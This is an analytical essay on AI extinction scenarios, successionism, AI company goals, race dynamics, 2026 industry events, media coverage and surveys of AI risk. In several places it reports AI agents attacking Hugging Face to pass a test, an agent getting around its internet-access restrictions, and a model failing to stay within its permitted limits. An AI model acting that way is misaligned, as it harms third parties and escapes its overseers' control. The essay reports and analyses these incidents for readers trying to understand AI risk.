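Humanity might also go extinct from a cause unrelated to AI. In *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, the brain researcher Reser (2022) proposes preparing for this with "Von Neumann's Ark", a self-repairing AI that would carry on without people. The name refers to John von Neumann, who studied how machines could copy themselves. Reser's idea is much more modest than Sutton's because nobody has to step aside. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, records similar hopes. Some speakers want AI to carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, and others point out that machines could hibernate and repair themselves.

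An ark that only preserved knowledge would be fairly easy to build, but one that repaired itself indefinitely would need a self-sufficient industry to supply it, since hibernation could only make its spare parts last longer.

A finished ark would also inadvertently remove a reason for a cautious AI to keep people alive, which is that it still needs their labour. The ark would need a reliable way to tell that everyone was dead, because a false alarm could activate a machine with its own factories while the planet was still full of people.

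### Would anyone benefit?

A world of machines could be worth nothing to anybody if none of them were conscious. In his book Superintelligence (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, and compared it to Disneyland without children. He worried that even if early machines were conscious, competition might remove that consciousness. Companies might find it more efficient to divide a mind's work among specialised programs that feel nothing, much as a firm replaces an employee with contractors. Kulveit and colleagues cite this scenario when discussing the kind of future that gradual disempowerment might produce.

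Bostrom's objection is particularly strong against *A gentle apocalypse*, which treats the question of whether AI is conscious as badly posed and describes the AI as a set of statistical models with no interests of its own. If that description is right, the "child" humanity leaves behind can't enjoy its inheritance. Moravec has a better answer, since he hoped to move human minds into machines. But he still has to show that a program which behaves exactly like a person also has experiences, and comparing the program's output with that of living tissue would not show this.

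Reser's theory of the difference is that consciousness depends on a mind's successive states overlapping, so that some of what it holds in memory carries over from one moment to the next. On this view, a language model that answers one question and stops is unlikely to be conscious, and designers could keep AI tools that way by giving them short tasks, no lasting picture of themselves and no goal of self-maintenance. An ark would need long-term goals and constant self-maintenance, so by Reser's criteria it would be much more likely to be conscious than an ordinary tool. That would answer Bostrom in the ark's case, but Reser's theory is one of many and nobody has confirmed it.

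This uncertainty should count against irreversible replacement. People know that they are conscious and have good reason to think other people are, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about machines. In supporting replacement, a person who gave machine consciousness a 50% chance would accept an even chance that all human experience would end and the machines left behind would experience nothing.

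### Descent and consent

Moravec, Sutton and *A gentle apocalypse* all describe machines as humanity's offspring. If machines were conscious, their makers might well have duties towards them, as parents have towards children. But it would not follow that the machines had a right to take their makers' place. Children inherit when their parents die, and most people would think very badly of a child who hastened a parent's death to inherit sooner.

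Knowing that humans made the successors would also reveal little about what they would be like. People make things that nobody regards as a legacy, such as the poison a factory dumps in a river. Successionists therefore need the machines to share something that people value, such as curiosity or kindness. AI systems learn from human writing, so they could inherit some of these traits, but that writing also contains cruelty, and an AI can learn to imitate kindness without having it. A reader of *A gentle apocalypse* objected that if all that matters is that somebody carries on, then no past genocide or famine mattered either, because there were always survivors. The writer replied that such events do matter and cause terrible suffering but might look smaller over a long enough period, a view that few people living through one would accept.

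Even a good successor would need humanity's permission, and it is hard to see who could give it. An adult can choose to have no children, or to spend a fortune on building AI, but neither choice gives them authority over a neighbour who wants grandchildren. A majority vote would not solve this, because most people don't think a majority may vote a minority out of existence, and children could not take part. The problem is worse for Sutton, whose argument starts from the premise that nobody has the authority to decide how humanity should run the world. If that is right, nobody can give the world away on humanity's behalf either.

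*A gentle apocalypse* describes a scenario in which each person chooses only for themselves, which seems to avoid the difficulty, but nobody ever decides that humanity should end. It also includes a joke that people could ask their AI for persuasive blog posts about why it isn't so bad if robots take over. If people accept being replaced because their successor wrote the arguments for it, their consent is worth very little.

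Uploading or enhancing volunteers is much easier to defend if everyone else can stay as they are. That would require a lasting guarantee of land, food and legal protection for those who refused, and Kulveit doubts that people could enforce it once nobody needed them. A successionist who took consent seriously would therefore have to solve gradual disempowerment first.

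## What AI developers say they are aiming for

The leading AI companies openly aim to automate human work, automate AI research, and get ahead of rival companies or states. None of them names creating successors to humans as a goal, and their heads have publicly treated human extinction as a danger. People often accuse AI companies of trying to replace humanity, but in doing so they conflate these four aims.

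Developers' good intentions would not rule out this outcome, because gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it. But their aims do affect how it could be prevented. Somebody would have to stop a company that wanted to replace people, while a company that wanted to keep people in charge but felt unable to slow down alone might welcome a rule that slowed its competitors too.

### Automating human work

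In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI describes the artificial general intelligence it aims to build as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and promises that it will benefit all of humanity. Taken literally, this is a plan to build machines that could do most jobs better than people. People would not necessarily lose all those jobs, since chess grandmasters still earn a living even though programs have outperformed all of them for decades.

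OpenAI's chief executive now emphasizes the question of who will hold power more. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few" and to give general AI to as many people as possible. He also says governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the wealth, but he does not promise that people will keep their jobs. Wide access would not give people control either, because subscribers can use an AI system only on the company's terms.

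Altman has been blunter about work before, predicting that "the price of labor will fall toward zero" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He wanted governments to tax capital and give citizens a share of it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects human labour to stay valuable for a while, but thinks AI will be too capable and too cheap for this to continue in the long run. He mentions a universal basic income as a small part of the answer.

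Both men therefore expect an economy close to the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, but they expect people to live well in it. Their proposals would replace people's wages, but not the influence people have when their work is needed.

### The robot programmes

Automating physical work takes robots. Tesla makes its own humanoid, Optimus, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said the robot could eventually account for about 80% of the company's value. Google DeepMind, whose stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, mainly supplies the software. In March 2025 it announced Gemini Robotics, a model that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. It trained the model mostly on a two-armed robot and then adapted it to Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik.

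Cotra expects this approach to work, with one general-purpose model learning many tasks. Google DeepMind presented it as a way to make AI helpful to people in the physical world, and published tests of whether a robot recognises that an action would be dangerous. Both companies' plans depend on having people as customers, but software that let a robot do any job in a house or a factory would also remove one of the main obstacles to machines running without people.

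On a call with investors in October 2025, Musk said he was uncomfortable about building a "robot army" unless he had a "strong influence" over it. He was talking about his own control of Tesla, though out of context the remark sounds like a worry that robots might escape human control. Shareholders were about to vote on a pay package that could raise his stake to about 25%, and he feared that without a larger stake they might remove him after he had built the robots. He added that they should still be able to fire him if he went insane. That November they approved the package, which includes a target of a million robots.

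The remark therefore isn't evidence that Musk wants robots to replace people or expects them to rebel, but it raises the question of who would command the robot army, which was still a plan at the time. Amadori and colleagues discuss "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system uses it to override a government. Robots that obeyed one person perfectly would make such a coup easier, because human soldiers can refuse an order.

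### Automating AI research

OpenAI's most specific targets concern its own staff's work. On a livestream in October 2025, Altman announced that the company wanted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have met the first target and gives March 2028 as the date for the second.

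OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It used its own measurements to judge whether it had built one. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. But over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

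OpenAI says it wants an automated researcher because the system would make advanced AI cheaper and could work on safety. The company says this researcher would work "under human supervision". It distinguishes this from full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and admits it doesn't yet know how to reach that safely.

In practice, supervised AI research could be hard to tell apart from unsupervised research. If the supervisors can't follow the work, they may approve everything, and the research will continue much as it would without them. In the scenario AI 2027, staff at the fictional company OpenBrain are supervising an AI called Agent-4 while it designs its successor. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, saying that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

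Anthropic is warier in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's head, Amodei (2026), writes that recursive self-improvement has already begun across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

### Getting ahead

The companies give a similar reason for wanting to lead: somebody worse might lead instead. In its Charter, OpenAI says that it must be at the cutting edge because advocating for safety would not be enough. It also fears a race that leaves too little time for precautions, so it promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building general AI before it does. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

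Altman's 2026 principles contain no such promise, only an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that the last principle explicitly reserves the right to change course. That is honest about an uncertain future, but it also makes the other four principles easier to abandon.

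Amodei, of Anthropic, wants democracies to lead in AI, as well as his own company. Amadori and colleagues quote him saying that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". He has also written that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into a lasting advantage. Anthropic once made a similar case in a document for investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

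Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher cited by Amadori and colleagues, thinks the AI race between the United States and China is largely a story told by American companies that benefit from it, and that the real race is between those companies. He accepts that the story could lead to a race between the two countries, because a government that believes its rival is racing will probably race too.

### Creating successors

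Among the heads of leading AI companies, Altman has come closest to successionism, in his 2017 essay The Merge. He predicted that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He wrote that people might serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or they could merge with machines. He favoured merging as the better chance of survival. His position is far from Sutton's argument that people should prepare to give up control, though some people would still call a merger a kind of replacement.

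In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing required little of them, and some people who work in AI may privately welcome AI successors to humanity, as Larry Page of Google reportedly does. But nothing in the companies' plans requires humans to die out. There is much better support for the charge that they are building technology they believe could kill everyone, because they have said so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, including through deliberate misuse.

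### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI replaces much human labour, but countries and economies stay recognisable and people remain at least as owners and consumers. Under the *extinction doctrine*, people lose control of superintelligence and die out or permanently lose their power. Under the *dominance doctrine*, whoever builds superintelligence first gains overwhelming power over everyone else.

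The dominance doctrine depends on AI doing AI research, because the leader's AI can then build the next model faster than a rival's can, and the gap widens. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons or disable the enemy's defences, until it can disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. Under this reasoning, a country that came second by a few months might stay second forever, which is a very strong reason to hurry.

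The belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate also assumes that the winner can control it. People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction mostly agree that nobody could control a superintelligence with the wrong goals. They disagree about whether developers will learn to give it the right goals in time. Racing leaves less time to learn this, so people who race because they expect to stay in control make losing control more likely.

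Few people fit neatly into one doctrine, so the categories are more useful for sorting arguments than people. Amodei, for example, wants democracies to have a lasting lead, expects AI to do most work and gives a substantial probability to catastrophe. These views are compatible because the first is a hope, the second a prediction and the third a fear.

### The race as a game

A simple game with invented numbers shows how two developers could take a risk that neither wants. Developers A and B can each be careful or go fast. If people keep control of AI, the developer who finishes first gets 100 points and the other gets 20. If both finish together, each gets 60. If people lose control, both get nothing. The chance of losing control is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one goes fast and 40% if both do.

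Each payoff is the chance that people keep control multiplied by the developer's points. For example, if A goes fast while B is careful, A gets 0.80 × 100 = 80 and B gets 0.80 × 20 = 16.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 57, B 57 | A 16, B 80 |
| A goes fast | A 80, B 16 | A 36, B 36 |

A does better by going fast whatever B does. It gets 80 instead of 57 if B is careful, and 36 instead of 16 if B goes fast. B has the same choice, so both go fast. Each ends up with 36, when both could have had 57 by being careful, and the chance of losing control rises from 5% to 40%. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

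The result depends on treating loss of control as no worse than getting nothing. A developer who expected to die would surely rate it lower. If both developers rate it at −200, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does. For example, if B is careful, A gets 47 by being careful and 40 by being fast.

However, belief in dominance can restart the race. Suppose both developers still rate loss of control at −200, but each also rates its rival's victory at −150.

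| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 47, B 47 | A −160, B 40 |
| A goes fast | A 40, B −160 | A −44, B −44 |

Now each developer wants to be careful if the other is careful, and to go fast if the other goes fast. Two careful developers have no reason to change as long as each is nearly certain the other will stay careful. With these numbers, A should go fast if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that B will.

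The two versions call for different remedies. In the first, inspectors alone would achieve nothing, since A would go fast even if it knew that B was being careful. A law could solve this version by imposing a penalty of more than 23 points for going fast. So could a reward of the same size for being careful, such as extra customers or better recruits. In the second version, it might be enough for inspectors to assure each developer that the other was being careful.

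Real developers make this choice repeatedly, there are more than two of them, and they can partly observe each other. The followers' speed may also depend on the leader's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If that is right, the leader gives up less by slowing down than it would in the game.

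### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, used to commit the company to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. This is the reasoning of A in the first table, who gets 16 by being careful while B goes fast.

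In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for international limits on the speed of AI development. Pacing is a weaker demand than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes a reader who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. He writes that most signers would be content with progress that was extremely fast by historical standards.

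OpenAI had to stop some of its work that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (reward-based training) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Then it found signs that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and restricted it to more secure computers. The computing power that OpenAI devoted to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59% in a week, but its researchers moved the spare chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

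OpenAI itself published these figures and correctly concluded that limits on one model shift computing power elsewhere. Moving work to weaker models may still have reduced the danger, but it did little to slow research as a whole. A pause intended to gain time would therefore also have to cover how the freed chips are used.

In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement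 with rivals such as China.

Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also backed Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect people from misuse of a finished model, but not from a model that escaped control inside the company, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

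Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China. It had some grounds for this, since Amodei is in effect asking China to accept limits while trying to keep it behind by denying it advanced chips.

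Later that month OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits. Giving up a product launch is stronger evidence of restraint than publishing an essay.

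On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the agreement. Honest auditors might be all that two developers that distrust each other need in the second version of the game, but in the first version a signatory would gain by breaking the agreement.

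### Six weeks and fourteen days

Less than two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, give evaluators access, keep to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pace the most advanced development as a whole.

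He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up about half its lead. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

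Anthropic will also wait fourteen days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), which is more than four times as long. The game would lead one to expect this difference, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, and it loses much less if they must wait too.

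Neither company stopped releasing models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") points out that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month as the second essay. Both companies answered that they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not end it.

### The companies' case and the critics'

Amodei defends Anthropic by appealing to what he calls a race to the top. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies soon become interested in the practice. He is trying to reward companies for being careful. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up everyone else. He still rejects a pause, because authoritarian states might get ahead, because the benefits of AI would be enormous, and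 because he believes careful developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing others into both. This is a bad trade if even the most responsible practices are inadequate. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or how it would find out that it couldn't. The second omission is more serious, because a misaligned system that waited before acting on its goals would give its makers few signs that they should stop.

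The access given to outside evaluators is a good test of the developers' promises. Six researchers from METR have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. This is far more than outsiders had before, but thezvi objects that it is still less than full employee access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators with only partial access can report some violations but can't assure a rival that there are none.

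Other critics think the proposed law would fail even if everyone obeyed it. Andrew Yoon, of the safety organisation CivAI, told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argue that regulators don't know how to judge a new model's dangers, so approving models one at a time would only give dangerous work official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until there are federal rules. Under their bill, American developers could no longer race each other to build superintelligence, but competition with China would remain unless China agreed to something similar.

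Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic means it. He says its lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm were imminent. Bullock says people at Anthropic call the draft a mistake, which he doesn't find plausible. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law and that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities.

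Anthropic may want everyone to slow down, even though it won't slow down much on its own. The record also fits a company that says this while working to avoid strict rules, and so far the lobbying supports Bullock. He proposes writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. The new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, could do that from January 2027, though Trump could veto the bill.

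## Why people tell these scenarios and what telling them does

Four days before Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI might soon kill everyone. He later wrote that he needed to get better at explaining how that could happen, because "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

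People tell these scenarios partly to explain how software could kill 8.3 billion people, a question a reporter asked in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, thought a much smarter AI might trick somebody into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggested that an AI could make new organisms in an automated laboratory without tricking anyone. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared this to building a Lego model without instructions. The sequence, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one mistake can ruin the result. An AI could try again after a failure, but repeated attempts would give people more chances to notice.

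Details make a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true, because each one could be wrong. Yet people often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion was only one of many ways the break could happen. A vivid scenario can likewise persuade people that extinction is possible and leave them too sure of how it would happen.

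Details also help critics find weak steps. Vitalik Buterin could object to the feeble defences in AI 2027 because Kokotajlo and his colleagues described what each side did. Sienicki and Sienicki give no instructions for causing harm, but they look for conditions and intermediate quantities that researchers could measure. This partly answers Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Her objection is strong when someone predicts extinction without explaining how it would happen, but researchers can test many earlier steps, such as whether robots can repair one another without help.

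Forecasters can use some of these steps as milestones, as Cotra does with self-sufficient AI. A milestone needs a clear definition as well as a date. Coxon said things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, but by the EU's loose definition, loss of control had arguably already happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

Other people tell the scenarios to win support for regulation. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, though one reader quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* complained that he had offered "zero solutions". Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("A chance of human extinction exists, says a former researcher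 at big AI labs"), Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate how many insiders are afraid, only to show that some are.

Entertainment is the oldest reason people tell these scenarios, and it affects which ones people know. Films tend to show long wars, so audiences may picture extinction as a war that humanity could still win.

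### How the warning became a headline

In the most widely shared sentence from his resignation, Coxon wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* presented this as Coxon's own statement that AI could kill everyone by then. He evidently shares the fear, but his claim about his colleagues' beliefs was newer and more surprising.

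The headlines also left out Coxon's distinction between current and future models. He told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He feared later systems that might improve themselves faster than people could supervise them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he too said current models were not an extinction threat.

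Hubinger's estimate changed even within one article. The text of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives it as his own estimate for the next ten years, but the summary at the top attributes it to "researchers" and applies it to "this decade", which had about four years left.

One headline presented loss of control as extinction. Chivers (2026) is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but the summary below quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which humans could survive.

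Leaving out a condition can change a number even more. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Suppose he also thought that such measures were as likely as not, and would cut the risk to 10%. These two figures are invented, but with them his overall estimate would be

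0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

A headline that gave only the 70% would greatly exaggerate his estimate and leave out his view that the danger depended on what governments and companies did next.

Some coverage was more careful. In Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, which is in Greek, Bloomberg said the best answer to whether AI will kill everyone is that nobody knows, and the second-best is that it probably won't, but the odds are still worryingly high. Bloomberg added that people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

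The effect of Coxon's warning is hard to measure. His post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and Amodei's essay followed within days. But Amodei based his argument on the Hugging Face attack and the speed of AI research, and he might have published the essay without Coxon's warning.

### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. It asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey.

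Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") explains how AI Impacts got these figures. In December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Across three versions of the extinction question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

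The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in about a year, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, which can make a median jump. If 51 people say 5% and 50 say 10%, the median is 5%. If one person switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only a twentieth of a percentage point. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that opinion changed dramatically.

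The low response rate is a more serious problem. In the survey, 51% gave a chance of 10% or more, but the true share would be about 5% if nobody who ignored the invitation would have done so, and about 95% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that people underrate its reliability because they misunderstand the method.

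Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at a public Harvard event about the dangers of AI gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event. AI Impacts reduced this self-selection bias by inviting everyone on a list of published researchers.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, their answers gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about such framing effects, and a 56-year gap between the answers to two similar questions suggests that many researchers don't have settled views. The extinction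 question also includes permanent disempowerment, so the 10% is not an estimate of extinction alone.

The researchers also disagree with each other. A quarter gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance justify much the same policy, since anyone would want to greatly reduce either risk. The reader is right about whether to act, but a government might accept a much longer and costlier pause at 17%.

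AI Impacts also collected these answers before the incidents of 2026, and it thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of its respondents chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Opinion may have changed since 2024, but the different questions and samples could also explain some of the gap.

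### What the public believes

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. YouGov recruits from people who have signed up to take surveys online and weights their answers to match the population, so the poll has no response rate comparable to the 10% for AI Impacts' survey.

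With a sample of this size, random error is only two or three percentage points, but it is harder to know what people meant. One person might call a 20% chance of being wiped out "somewhat likely", while another might save those words for 60%. The reported question also gives no date, so the 53% may include people who were thinking of the distant future. The poll shows that most Americans no longer find the idea absurd, though they may not expect to die this way.

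In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles treats this combination of fear and everyday use as a puzzle, but it is easier to understand given that one person who stops using a chatbot does almost nothing to reduce the danger. Voting for a candidate who promised to regulate AI would be a better test of how seriously people take their answer.

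### Where opinions part

For *Why They Disagree*, three management researchers used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into types, such as statements about present facts, forecasts, and causal claims. *Why They Disagree* then compares optimists with pessimists and looks for the root of each disagreement, meaning a premise the two sides would still dispute if they agreed on everything else.

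The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk and found that 82% had incompatible conclusions. If people disagreed equally about every type of premise, each type would cause disagreements in proportion to how often speakers used it.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
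| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about forecasts and causes. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety work can keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems blocking attacks by bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because software that keeps changing itself would have to stay free of serious errors forever.

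New evidence could narrow disagreements of this kind. For example, some optimists argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to cause harm, because people, not evolution, design it. A few months after the last of these interviews, OpenAI's agents attacked another company because this looked useful for passing a test. The attack weakens the optimists' argument, since the agents didn't need a drive for survival or dominance to cause harm.

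Podcast guests are not a representative group, and most of their arguments contained unstated premises that the language models had to fill in. Two people checked the models' work on thirty speakers. An earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, though it did little to change their minds. Values would surely matter more in an argument with successionists, who don't all accept that replacing humanity would be bad.

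### Does it distract from present harms?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed the extinction question in an earlier round of its survey. It also reports a common complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from problems AI already causes, including discrimination and the loss of privacy.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, some participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. All then rated how much various risks concerned them. Those who had read about catastrophe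 became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants in general were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that people can worry about both. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after people had read a few headlines, and opinions aren't limited the way money and a parliament's time are. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on privacy. Whether the two issues compete depends partly on the law in question, because outside auditors could check a model for both discrimination and signs of deception.

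The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey don't seem distracted either. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI's use in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked to give their main concern in their own words.

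### Is it marketing?

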